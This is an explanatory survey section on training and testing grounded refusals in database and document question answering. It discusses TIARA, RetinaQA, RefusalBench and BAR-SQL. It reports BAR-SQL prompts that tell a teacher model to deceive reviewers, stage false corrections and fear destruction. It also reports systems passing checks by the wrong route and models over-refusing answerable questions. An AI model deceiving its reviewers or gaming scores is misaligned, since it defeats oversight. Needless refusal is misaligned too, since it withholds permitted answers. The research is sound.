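Patidar and colleagues tested three systems, and TIARA performed best overall. They trained TIARA once on answerable questions alone and once on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They also tried each version with a threshold that makes the system refuse when its confidence in an entity or a logical form is too low.

They scored both the answer and the logical form. The answer score measures overlap with the correct list of answers. For an unanswerable question, the correct output is "no answer". The logical-form score is the share of questions for which the system produced exactly the right logical form or correctly reported that none was possible.

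| TIARA's training | Answerable questions: logical form | Unanswerable questions: answer | Unanswerable questions: logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions only | 79.2 | 59.0 | 9.0 |
| The same, with a threshold | 74.1 | 70.8 | 41.8 |
| Unanswerable questions included | 78.3 | 86.8 | 52.3 |
| The same, with a threshold | 74.0 | 91.3 | 69.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions helped a great deal, and without a threshold it lowered the score on answerable questions by less than one point. But in every row, the answer score for unanswerable questions is far above the logical-form score. TIARA often used a wrong query to reach the correct result, which was no answer.

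When trained only on answerable questions, TIARA scored 56.9 for answers but zero for logical forms on questions whose relation was missing. It put some other relation into the query instead of reporting that the right one was missing. When the query found nothing, the scoring counted that as a correct "no answer".

In the car example, this would be like filtering by the wrong field, getting no rows, and telling the manager that the L9 had no leads in March. The manager would take that as a fact about sales. From an honest refusal, the manager would have learned that the database had no way to identify the L9.

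The answer score also gives credit for the opposite mistake. When only a fact is missing, the system should write the valid query and report that it finds nothing, but it gets the same answer score if it declares the query impossible. Adding a threshold to the version of TIARA trained on unanswerable questions lowered its logical-form score for missing facts from 63.7 to 53.4, while its answer score rose from 90.9 to 92.6, because it refused more often, including when it should have written a query.

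Part of the gap is ordinary error, because a slightly wrong query can also return nothing. Even so, a developer who counted only withheld answers would have scored the best version of TIARA at about 91% and missed that it produced the wrong query or the wrong diagnosis for roughly one in five unanswerable questions.

### Missing items that training did not cover

A model might do well on deletion examples by memorizing which items were deleted. GrailQAbility makes this possible because all its questions share one knowledge base with the same deletions. Once a relation is deleted, every question that needs it is unanswerable, in both the training and test data. The dataset has no restored pairs, in which the same question appears once with the relation and once without it.

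Patidar and colleagues measured the effect by separating test questions whose missing items had also made training questions unanswerable from those with at least one new missing item. The best version of TIARA scored 78.7 on logical forms in the first group and 62.0 in the second. Its answer score fell much less, from 94.5 to 88.5. So the model learned something general about missing items, but part of its success depended on the same items having been missing in training.

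Patidar and colleagues then looked more closely at questions with new gaps in the schema. Some of these questions also used a type or relation that appeared in answerable training questions, while others used none. The partly familiar questions were harder. TIARA's logical-form score was 64.0 on them and 72.4 on the unfamiliar ones, and without the threshold the scores were 20.0 and 41.9. The researchers think the familiar parts lead the model to treat the question as answerable.

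That is a problem for company data, where a knowledge deficit almost always occurs in an otherwise familiar question. The manager's question about the L9 is missing only one item, and it mentions months, provinces and leads, which the model has seen in many answerable questions.

Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024) built *RetinaQA* specifically for this benchmark. Most earlier systems generate a logical form piece by piece. RetinaQA assembles complete candidates, scores each against the question, and refuses if even the best one scores too low. It finds some candidates by following facts in the knowledge base. It builds others from the schema alone, so it can still write a valid query when the facts are missing.

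They also reran TIARA in their own setup, which gave it somewhat lower scores than before. Both systems in this comparison trained on unanswerable questions and used a threshold:

| Score | TIARA | RetinaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: logical form | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| Unanswerable questions: answer | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Unanswerable questions: logical form | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| Familiar gaps: logical form | 77.8 | 89.9 |
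| New gaps: logical form | 56.9 | 75.2 |

The two systems have almost the same answer scores on unanswerable questions, but RetinaQA's logical-form score is 15 points higher, which means it is right for the right reason much more often. It also does better on answerable questions, so it isn't just refusing everything.

Pangu, another system in the same comparison, shows how misleading the answer score can be. It had the same kind of training and a threshold. On questions with a missing fact, it scored 69.7 for its answers but less than 1 for its logical forms, because it mostly declared that no query was possible when one was.

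The design of a system can matter as much as its training data. RetinaQA, with a threshold but no unanswerable questions in its training data, had a logical-form score of 71.2 on unanswerable questions, higher than TIARA's score after training on such questions. But when RetinaQA refuses, it reports only that no valid query exists. As Faldu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain which part of the schema is missing, so a user would not know what to add.

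### Editing the database and keeping the question

In text-to-SQL, each example can have its own version of the schema, which makes it much easier to show the same question with and without a field. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Know What I don’t Know*, did this with 23,000 generated examples. They start with a question, a set of columns *C* and a correct query, choose a column *c* that the query uses, and delete it:

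$$C' = C \setminus \{c\}$$

Deleting a column from a table can make a question unanswerable without changing the question itself. For example, "What is the score where record is 0–2?" can be answered from a table with the columns Date, Attendance, Record and Score, but not after the Score column is deleted. Wang and colleagues then label the word "score" in the question as unanswerable, so the example also shows the model which word makes the question unanswerable.

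The method edits the table rather than the question because a table has a clear structure that a program can change precisely, while rewriting a question can alter its meaning in ways that are hard to control. The method also makes ambiguous examples by replacing a deleted column with new ones, such as replacing "Score" with "Our Score" and "Opponent Score".

Three annotators checked the columns added to create ambiguous examples in the development and test data and rejected about 5%. Wang and colleagues report no such check on the plain deletions, presumably because deleting a column that the query uses seems safe. Deletion often is safe when the question concerns a single small table, but a company's database has many tables and more ways to reach the same information.

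Some of what their best model learned from the examples carried over to real questions. On generated test data, it correctly labelled 80.3% of the words that referred to something missing, compared with 70.2% on 3,000 questions from a commercial product.

The method could not produce what Wang and colleagues call "calculation unanswerable" questions, because the formula they require was never in the table and so could not be deleted. In their example, the model is asked for China's balance of trade and the table has columns for imports and exports, but the model does not know the formula. In their study of failed questions from the same product, calculation unanswerable questions made up 6% of the ambiguous and unanswerable questions, compared with 30% for missing columns.

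This limitation comes from their data, in which the context is only a table. When the prompt contains metric definitions, as in BAR-SQL, a formula is as easy to delete as a column. One could put "balance of trade is exports minus imports" in the context, confirm that the model can answer, and then delete the definition. That would give a restored pair for a definition, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues made.

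Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also edit the database in *PRACTIQ*, but for a different reason. Users often don't know what a database contains, so it is realistic for a sensible question not to fit the schema. The researchers made 1,802 ambiguous and unanswerable examples, mostly from an existing set of answerable questions, and kept 1,034 of the original questions. In 718 examples, the question needs a column that does not exist.

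Each example is a short conversation. A user asks for the name of the airport with the code AKO, the assistant replies that the schema has no airport names, and the user asks for the country instead. The assistant then writes a query for the country. This shows that a refusal can be useful, though the user gets an answer to a different question.

PRACTIQ has more checks than the earlier datasets. Dong and colleagues run the modified queries on the modified database and discard those that fail. When a column is missing, however, this tests the query for the user's second question and doesn't show that the original question has become unanswerable. At the end, a language model sees the question and the altered database and decides whether the question is answerable or belongs to the intended category. This is the right test, but it relies on the same judgement that the training examples are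 supposed to teach.

Human annotators then checked 20 examples from each category. They agreed with the intended label for 95% of the examples with missing columns, and for 90% of those in which Dong and colleagues had replaced a column with two ambiguous ones. Some annotators judged these ambiguous questions to be answerable, perhaps because they saw another column that would do. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that some questions can still be answered another way after the original column is removed or replaced.

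In *PremiseSQL*, a larger benchmark, only about 15% of generated examples passed a strict review (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). A language model inserted a specific flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing condition, into ordinary database questions. A second model rejected 57.8% of the 15,192 candidates, and people then rejected 64.9% of the rest, leaving 2,248.

Lin and colleagues made the 200 examples with a missing table or column separately, by changing the schema, and added them all to the benchmark without the two-stage review. When a prompt warned that the question might contain errors, 16 recent models detected 59% of these cases on average, compared with 92% of the questions that contradicted the schema. Missing tables and columns may be harder to notice. But if some of those questions were still answerable, the models were right not to object and were scored as having missed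 an error.

### Making a restored pair

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these methods and applies them to variant A, in which the series field is missing.

1. **Confirm that the original question is answerable.** Run the correct query for the L9's net new leads in March. It should return 2 for Jiangsu and 3 for Zhejiang. Have a person check it against the metric definition, because agreement between several model-written queries doesn't prove that they are right.

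2. **Choose an item that the query needs.** Here this is `series_name`, which the query uses to select the L9.

3. **Delete the item and everything that depends on it.** Remove `series_name` from the description of `leads`, along with any sample values, entries in the name list and worked examples that mention it. Leave the question and the definition of net new leads unchanged.

4. **Look for another route to the answer.** Read through the remaining fields. In the small example, these are the customer, month, province and net-lead flag, none of which identifies a car. A real table might also have a `model_code` field with values such as "L9-Pro", and then a query could still select the L9. Ask a strong model to attempt the question as well, since it may find a route that a person overlooked.

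5. **Test any query that the model finds.** Compare its results with those of the original query on several versions of the data. If the model simply drops the series filter, it gets 3 and 3, which is wrong. But if customer 1007, who asked about the L6, were not in the table, the same query would return 2 and 3 and look correct. A real alternative gives the right result however the rows change.

6. **Decide what the example should teach.** If `model_code` does identify the series, the question is still answerable. Either keep the example with the new query as its correct response, which makes it a counterweight like variant C, or delete `model_code` too and return to step 4.

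7. **Write both responses.** With the field in place, the response is the original query. Without it, the response is a refusal such as "The context has no field for the car series, so I can't select the L9."

8. **Add a control.** Make a third version in which `series_name` is present but an unrelated field, such as the name of the dealer, is missing. The correct response is the original query. This is the kind of control that Zhang and colleagues used in TriageSQL.

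9. **Keep all versions together.** Put them all in the training data or all in the test data. If the intact version is in one and the altered version in the other, a model may recognise the question in the test and repeat the query that it learned.

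## What makes a refusal grounded

In variant A, the manager asks for the L9's net new leads, but the context has no field for the car series. Two models might both refuse:

- "Sorry, I can't answer this question with the available data."
- "The context has no field for the car series, so I can't select the L9."

Both responses spare the manager a wrong number. The apology is a generic refusal, because it would read the same if the metric definition or the whole `leads` table were missing. The other response tells the manager what to ask the data team for. Whether it is grounded also depends on why the model refused, and a single response can't show that. Three tests together can:

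1. **Naming:** the refusal names the item that is missing.
2. **Restoring:** the refusal disappears when the developer puts the item back.
3. **Irrelevant deletion:** no refusal appears when the developer deletes an item that the question doesn't need.

Let *c* be the complete context apart from the question *q*, *d* an item in *c* that *q* needs, and *e* one it doesn't need. The model should refuse and name *d* when given *c* ∖ {*d*}, but answer when given *c* or *c* ∖ {*e*}.

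The restoring and irrelevant-deletion tests catch models that refuse variant A for a bad reason:

| What the model has learned | Series field missing | Series field restored | Only the dealer's name missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question about the L9 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse whenever a familiar field is missing | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuse when no field identifies the car series | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

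A developer who tested only variant A would see three identical models.

The naming test is still necessary, because a model could behave like the one in the bottom row and give the manager only the apology. A model can also pass the naming test by luck. If every deletion example in the training data removes the series field, "no field for the car series" becomes a stock phrase too. The developer can check for this by deleting the province field instead and seeing whether the model names the province.

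### A looser use of the word

In work on document question answering, "grounded" often means only that the documents justify the refusal, whether or not the model says what they lack. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) introduced a score that combines the quality of answers, citations and refusals for models that should base their responses on supplied documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats groundedness and refusal separately. It counts an output as grounded if every factual claim in it has a source, and a refusal as correct if the model should have refused the request.

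Tracing claims to sources works poorly for refusals, because no single line shows that a definition is missing. For example, checking that a schema has no series field requires reading the whole schema.

Some datasets record the reason for each refusal. For *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which concerns conflicting evidence, two reviewers checked 128 refusal examples. They agreed that the evidence was insufficient in every case and that every written reason described the gap well. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, builds each test question around a known cause for refusal, which is necessary for scoring whether a refusal names the right cause. The model that writes the question must first identify why the original question calls for a refusal, and must keep that cause the same when it rewords the question or makes it one step of a longer one.

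### How BAR-SQL writes its reasons

Tian and colleagues know the cause of each refusal in their training data, because they created the gap themselves. They still need a reasoning trace for each example, and they produce these with a method they call Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning Synthesis. A large "teacher" model receives the context, the question and the response that the developers have already fixed. It then writes a trace that leads from the question to the response:

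$$R \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(R \mid E, C, Q, T)$$

Here *C* is the context, *Q* is the question, *T* is the fixed response, and *E* is a small set of human-annotated examples that standardise the format. The teacher samples the trace *R* from its probability distribution over texts, given all four.

Tian and colleagues give the teacher the response as well as *C* and *Q*, which are all a model has in ordinary use. The teacher then writes a trace that justifies the response, a step they call "reverse-reasoning". They then train the small model to write the trace first and the response afterwards.

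The trace for a refusal records a failed search. In the published example for a deleted field, the dates in the question are accepted, but no field represents the L9 series, so a query can't filter by it. Tian and colleagues say that such traces provide "a grounded rationale for the rejection rather than a generic refusal".

Giving the teacher the response is useful because the developers deleted the field and so know that the model should refuse. A teacher that had to work out the response itself might miss the gap and write a query, as strong general models often did when Tian and colleagues tested them on such questions.

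### Reasons written after the outcome

The drawback is that a teacher will write a failed search for any refusal it receives, even a mistaken one. Suppose the developers delete `series_name` but overlook a `model_code` field that also identifies the L9. The teacher must then explain why no query is possible, most easily by leaving `model_code` out of the trace, so the example contains a wrong label and a persuasive argument for it.

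One of the prompts that Tian and colleagues publish may show this, although it concerns a question to the user and not a refusal. In its example, the user asks for the L8's sales volume in Beijing without giving dates, and the fixed response is a request for a time range. The reason given in the trace is that the table stores sales by day, so a query can't filter by date until the user supplies dates. The date field it cites is real, but under BAR-SQL's business rules a question without a date refers to the current year. If that rule was in the context, the question was answerable and the trace justified an unnecessary request. The teacher had little chance of pointing this out, because its instructions were to argue from the structure of the tables without quoting the business rules.

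For deleted fields, Tian and colleagues prompt the teacher to construct its reasoning from the known result and to deceive reviewers who will judge whether it did so. They add that the teacher will be destroyed if the reviewers find out. They also invite it to pretend that it made an early mistake and then corrected it. Their prompt for ambiguous questions has similar wording about deceiving reviewers.

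The hesitations and corrections in these traces are staged, probably just to sound natural. A person inspecting the data can't treat them as signs of a real search, and the small model learns to imitate them.

The prompt for undefined metrics doesn't call for deception, but it requires every refusal to end with the same sentence: "Due to the lack of corresponding metric definitions, this question does not support querying." The trace before it must cite specific tables or fields, but the manager won't see them if the company's interface shows only the final answer. The fixed sentence is more useful than a bare apology because it gives a missing definition as the reason. But the wording is the same whether the undefined metric is high-intent leads or a conversion rate, so it fails the naming test. The published refusal for a deleted field is better because its final answer mentions the L9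 series.

Another weakness of the metric prompt, which matters for variant B, is that it gives the teacher the database schema but not the metric definitions, so the teacher searches for a missing definition among the tables and fields. That is good enough for high-intent leads if no field resembles them. For net new leads, the same search would find `is_net_leads`, and a model that had learned to search this way might mistake the flag for the definition.

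Tian and colleagues concede that their training checks only outcomes, not the intermediate reasoning. Early in reinforcement learning, the model writes traces that go through the tables one by one and note that the metric is absent from each. Later, it writes only that it has scanned the complete schema and found nothing. They welcome this change because shorter traces save time, but it makes refusals harder to check, since a model can write that sentence without comparing anything.

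### Can a backwards trace still be useful?

The best defense of BAR-SQL is that a reason can be true regardless of where it came from. Mathematicians often work backwards from a result they already believe, and this doesn't make their proofs less valid. If a trace contains the claim that `leads` has no series field, a program can check much of that claim by reading the field names in the schema. Developers could check every training trace this way and discard those that cite nonexistent fields or overlook relevant ones. Training the small model to list the relevant fields before answering may also help it decide correctly.

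This reply addresses whether the trace justifies the refusal, but it doesn't show that the model refused because of what the trace says. The restoring and irrelevant-deletion tests are better evidence of that because they depend on what the model does, not on what it writes about itself. Tian and colleagues report accuracy for each category of question, but not for the same question with and without its field. They therefore have good evidence that BAR-SQL refuses when it should, but much less evidence that its refusals are grounded. The difference can be large. For example, the knowledge-base systems tested on GrailQAbility withheld answers for the wrong reasons.

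### Detecting a gap and identifying it

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, measured separately whether a model refuses and whether it gives the right kind of reason. They started with 100 questions that came with a Wikipedia passage and 100 that came with ten passages from the web, some of them irrelevant. Leading models could answer all the questions in their original form. The researchers then used four language models to damage the questions or passages according to 176 written instructions, which fall into six categories:

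| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | "Who is the CEO?", when the passage describes only the company's products |
| Ambiguity | "What does the bat weigh?", when the passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another |
| False premise | "Why did the Mars division fail?", when the company has no such division |
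| Granularity mismatch | A request for the average salary, when the passage gives two salaries out of fifty |
| Epistemic mismatch | "Is this a good investment?", when the passage gives only the share price |

Each category has three levels of damage. At the low level, the model should still answer. For missing information, this level applies the irrelevant-deletion test to documents by deleting a detail that the question doesn't need, such as the colour of a car when the question asks for its top speed. At the medium level, the instruction might be to remove the clause that contains the answer, and at the high level, to replace the passage with one about Italian art.

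All four models then had to approve each damaged example and agree that a refusal would be for the intended reason. This left 1,600 examples with one passage and 1,506 with ten. An expert inspected 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage examples and 88.3% of the ten-passage ones. Ambiguity and missing information were the hardest categories to produce, which fits the trouble database researchers have had making sound deletions.

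The models could either answer or return a code for one of the categories. Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the code was right. The best model on single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With ten passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model scored 47.4%. These tests date from June and July 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

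A model can correctly refuse a question without identifying the right reason for refusing. On single passages, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but when it correctly refused, it chose the right category only 54.1% of the time. It also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered, so it caught gaps mainly by refusing so often. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly refused only 17.8% of the answerable questions but answered 21.5% of those it should have refused.

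Models often gave "missing information" as their reason for refusing when the question called for a different reason. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on questions where information really was missing and below 52% in every other category. A model that always gave this reason would score 100% on missing information without diagnosing anything, so GPT-4o's high score is weak evidence that it understood what was missing.

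Some of these errors are disagreements about labels. If a passage gives two salaries out of fifty, "missing information" is a reasonable label, and a refusal that asked for the other 48 salaries would be more helpful than the code for a granularity mismatch. Muhamed and colleagues told the models to choose "missing information" only if no more specific category applied, so the models broke the instructions, but the reason the models gave was often defensible. No model got more than 31.1% of the granularity cases right.

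*RefusalBench* doesn't apply the full naming test, because the models had to return only a code. Variants A and B would both get the code for missing information, so the manager would not learn whether to ask for a field or a definition. The scores also can't distinguish a model that can identify exactly what is missing from one that can detect only that something is wrong.

Muhamed and colleagues found that letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before responding improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The training method made a larger difference in their tests of the open OLMo 2 family. Teaching a model to prefer better responses to worse ones gave higher refusal accuracy than supervised fine-tuning at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, the accuracy was 3.4 times as high, but even the largest model reached only 19.3%. If refusing and identifying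 the reason are separate skills, developers can also reward them separately, as the Abstain-R1 method does.

### Two kinds of refusal inside a model

Models also refuse for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as when a request is dangerous or invades someone's privacy. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked inside models to see whether these refusals and knowledge-based ones work the same way. If they do, a model may be adding its stated reason to a more general decision to refuse.

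They needed prompts that differ in the reason for refusing and in little else, so they wrote sets of four:

| Prompt | Asks for the phone number of | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | A character in a novel | Refuse: there is no such number to find |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | A named private resident of the user's building | Refuse: the number is private |
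| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

The researchers kept 213 sets in which every model refused and answered as expected. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and in a version they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Son and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, just before the model began its response. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the control's hidden state from the refusal's and averaged the differences:

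$$d^{K}_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h_\ell(x_i^{KR}) - h_\ell(x_i^{KC})\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the hidden state at layer ℓ, *KR* marks a knowledge refusal and *KC* marks its control. The result is a direction in hidden-state space that points from answering towards refusing. The same calculation on the safety prompts gives *d*<sup>S</sup>.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, so the two kinds of refusal have a good deal in common.

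Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a part specific to its type, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. This sounds like further evidence, but it is the same result in another form. They define the shared direction as the one halfway between *d*<sup>K</sup> and *d*<sup>S</sup>, so both lengths follow from the cosine similarity *s*:

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{2}}$$

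Even two unrelated directions would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure.

A simple classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls could also tell knowledge refusals from theirs, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 0.5. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds of refusal share, while knowledge refusals have more that is specific to them. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models and, for one of them, on 125 prompt sets from a different source.

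The parts specific to each type become prominent mostly in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final directions into vocabulary, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two types separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers call this "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds.

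In a test, adding the directions to a model's hidden states while it responded to harmless prompts made refusals more common. The effect was strong in Llama and weak in Gemma. In a published example, adding the knowledge-specific part made the refusal sound more like a lack of information, and adding the safety-specific part made it sound more like a matter of rules. The order of events is less certain than the phrase suggests, because the asymmetry between the classifiers already appeared in early layers.

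The finding gives developers who want grounded refusals a reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof of what triggered the refusal. It would also help explain how a model in *RefusalBench* could be good at refusing but poor at saying why. But the knowledge prompts in this study are about fictional or unverifiable things and include no tables or definitions. Choosing between "I lack the information" and "this is private" is also much easier than working out which of a hundred fields is missing.

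Restored pairs would allow a closer test. Researchers could use variant A without `series_name` as the refusal prompt and variant A with it as the control. The same subtraction would give a direction for a missing field, which they could compare with the direction for a missing definition to see whether the model represents the two gaps differently before it generates any text.

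## Rewarding refusals and the naming of what is missing

Deletion examples show a model what a good refusal looks like. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own responses, usually in a way that discourages refusals.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam. A student who gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank should always guess when unsure. Likewise, if a model's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better choice however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way.

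In variant B, where the definition of net new leads is missing, a model could pick at random among the four counting rules in the earlier table. It would match the company's figures one time in four and earn 0.25 on average, while a refusal would earn nothing.

One remedy is to charge for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering is then better than abstaining only if

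$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for answering is therefore −1 point at 80% confidence and +0.5 points at 95%. The prompt should state the threshold, because otherwise the model has no information about how cautious to be.

This proposal is for tests, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. Variant B is still a problem because the model has to estimate its chance of guessing the company's rule and has little to base that estimate on. Another remedy is to add questions that have no supported answer and score a refusal as correct.

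### Mixing in problems without an answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tried this in mathematics. They took 40,307 competition problems and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, make some of them unanswerable in one of five ways:

- delete a condition that the solution needs
- make a condition vague, such as by replacing the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers"
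- introduce a condition that cannot hold
- ask about something that the problem never mentions
- delete the question itself

The model chose whichever change suited the problem, and could decline if none did.

Removing one condition can leave a problem without a single answer. In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number, which is 7. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts with 1, the answer could still be 7, but it could also be 37, erased from a list running from 27 to 44. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This is a forced answer like the wrong count of leads, since the model supplied the missing condition itself and calculated correctly from it.

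Two of the researchers inspected 300 random samples and judged that o3-mini had made 86.93% of the problems properly unanswerable. Roughly one in eight was faulty, and some of those were still solvable, so they taught the model trained on them to refuse needlessly. The two researchers' final agreement was only moderate, which suggests that even experts find it hard to tell whether a difficult problem is missing necessary information.

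Song and colleagues then trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for answering a solvable problem correctly or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

With solvable problems alone, training made the models refuse less. On a set of unanswerable word problems that people had written, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often after training, and this is the "tax" in the title. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones more than reversed the fall in most models:

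| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: solvable only | With 10% unanswerable | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: solvable only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Unanswerable competition problems, refused | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
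| MATH-500, correct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

There is probably no single right proportion. The smallest model barely learned to refuse at 10% and needed about 30%. Larger shares lowered some models' average accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, it fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

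The score of 0.99 on the factual questions could mean that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, or only that they started refusing factual questions in general. Song and colleagues take it as evidence of the first, and it looks like the most impressive result because the training contained only mathematics. But all the answerable tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 1.00 here without lowering its scores on the other tests.

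This reward also doesn't measure whether the model names what is missing, because the correct response to every unanswerable problem is the same generic three-word refusal.

### The reward in BAR-SQL

Tian and colleagues use two training stages. They start with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and fine-tune it on their 20,000 examples. (They give the number of passes through the data as five in one place and ten in another.) They then apply GRPO, with limits that keep each update small and keep the model close to its fine-tuned version. The reward for each response has four parts:

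$$R = 1.5\,R_{\text{acc}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{gram}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{len}}$$

| Part | When the correct response is a query | When the correct response is text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *R*<sub>acc</sub> | 1 if it returns the right result, otherwise partial credit | Similarity to the reference response |
| Format, *R*<sub>fmt</sub> | 1 if the trace and the answer are in their proper tags | The same |
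| Grammar, *R*<sub>gram</sub> | 1 if the database accepts the query | 1 if the response is also text |
| Length, *R*<sub>len</sub> | 0 normally, falling to −1 near the length limit | The same |

The partial credit for a wrong query is the average of two scores, one for how closely its structure matches the correct query and one for how closely its results match.

For a refusal, a small model converts the response and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and the program computes the cosine similarity ρ between them:

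$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \rho \ge 0.96 \\ 0.8\rho & \text{if } 0.90 \le \rho < 0.96 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Consider variant A, where the context has no field for the car series. If every response has the right format and a safe length, the totals are:

| Response | Accuracy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with similarity 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.455 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 3.355 |
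| Refusal with similarity 0.92 | 0.736 | 1.104 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 3.004 |
| Correct refusal in different words, similarity below 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Forced query that the database accepts | 0 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Forced query that the database rejects | 0 | 1.0 |

Under the grammar equation as printed, a correct refusal in unfamiliar words earns exactly as much as a forced query that runs, because the equation gives any valid query full credit even when the correct response is a refusal. The accompanying text describes a different rule, under which a query in place of a text response gets zero for grammar. The forced query would then earn 1.0 in total.

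The difference matters once GRPO compares the responses in a group. Suppose that the 16 responses to variant A fall into four equal sets. Their advantages are:

| Four responses of each kind | Advantage, equation as printed | Advantage, rule as described |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, similarity 0.97 | +1.25 | +1.12 |
| Refusal, similarity 0.92 | +0.71 | +0.74 |
| Correct refusal in different words | −0.98 | −0.45 |
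| Forced query that runs | −0.98 | −1.41 |

Under either rule, training makes a correct refusal less likely if its wording differs from the reference. Over many updates, this would push the model towards the reference wording.

The two rules differ most early on. In a group with 15 forced queries that run and one correct refusal in the model's own words, the printed equation gives all 16 responses a reward of 1.9, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about refusing. The rule in the text gives the refusal an advantage of +3.87. Fine-tuning makes this case rarer by teaching the model the reference wording beforehand, which is one reason the two stages work well together.

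Similarity is also a weak test of whether a refusal names the missing definition. "No field is defined for the L9 series" and "No field is defined for the L8 series" differ by one character, so an embedding model would probably rate them as nearly identical, although only one names the missing definition correctly. For undefined metrics, the reward can't encourage naming at all, because the prompt used to generate the reference refusals made them all end with the same sentence. A model that outputs this sentence gets nearly the full reward whichever metric is missing.

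A program could check deletion examples more directly. The developers know they removed `series_name`, so the program could test whether the refusal mentions the car series and ignore the rest of the wording. It would also have to count the other items the refusal mentions, or a model could earn the reward by listing every plausible field.

### What each stage of training achieved

The test set contains 1,262 examples that Tian and colleagues kept out of training but made in the same way. For responses in text, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the reference three times and the majority decided. The scores rose at both stages:

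| Category | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted field | 0% | 42.37% | 93.31% |
| Undefined metric | 0% | 86.12% | 92.27% |
| Omitted constraint | 0% | 55.80% | 92.36% |
| Ambiguous question | 0% | 68.75% | 94.51% |
| Field moved to another table | 10.17% | 77.97% | 93.22% |
| Standard query | 14.08% | 62.32% | 90.75% |

Imitation was nearly enough for undefined metrics, where one stock sentence is always right and the model may be able to tell from a metric's name that it should refuse. Deleted fields were much harder, because the question looks like one the model has answered many times and the only sign that it should refuse is the missing field. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score on these questions. It also improved the score on queries that needed a field in its new position, so the model didn't get better at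 refusing simply by refusing more often.

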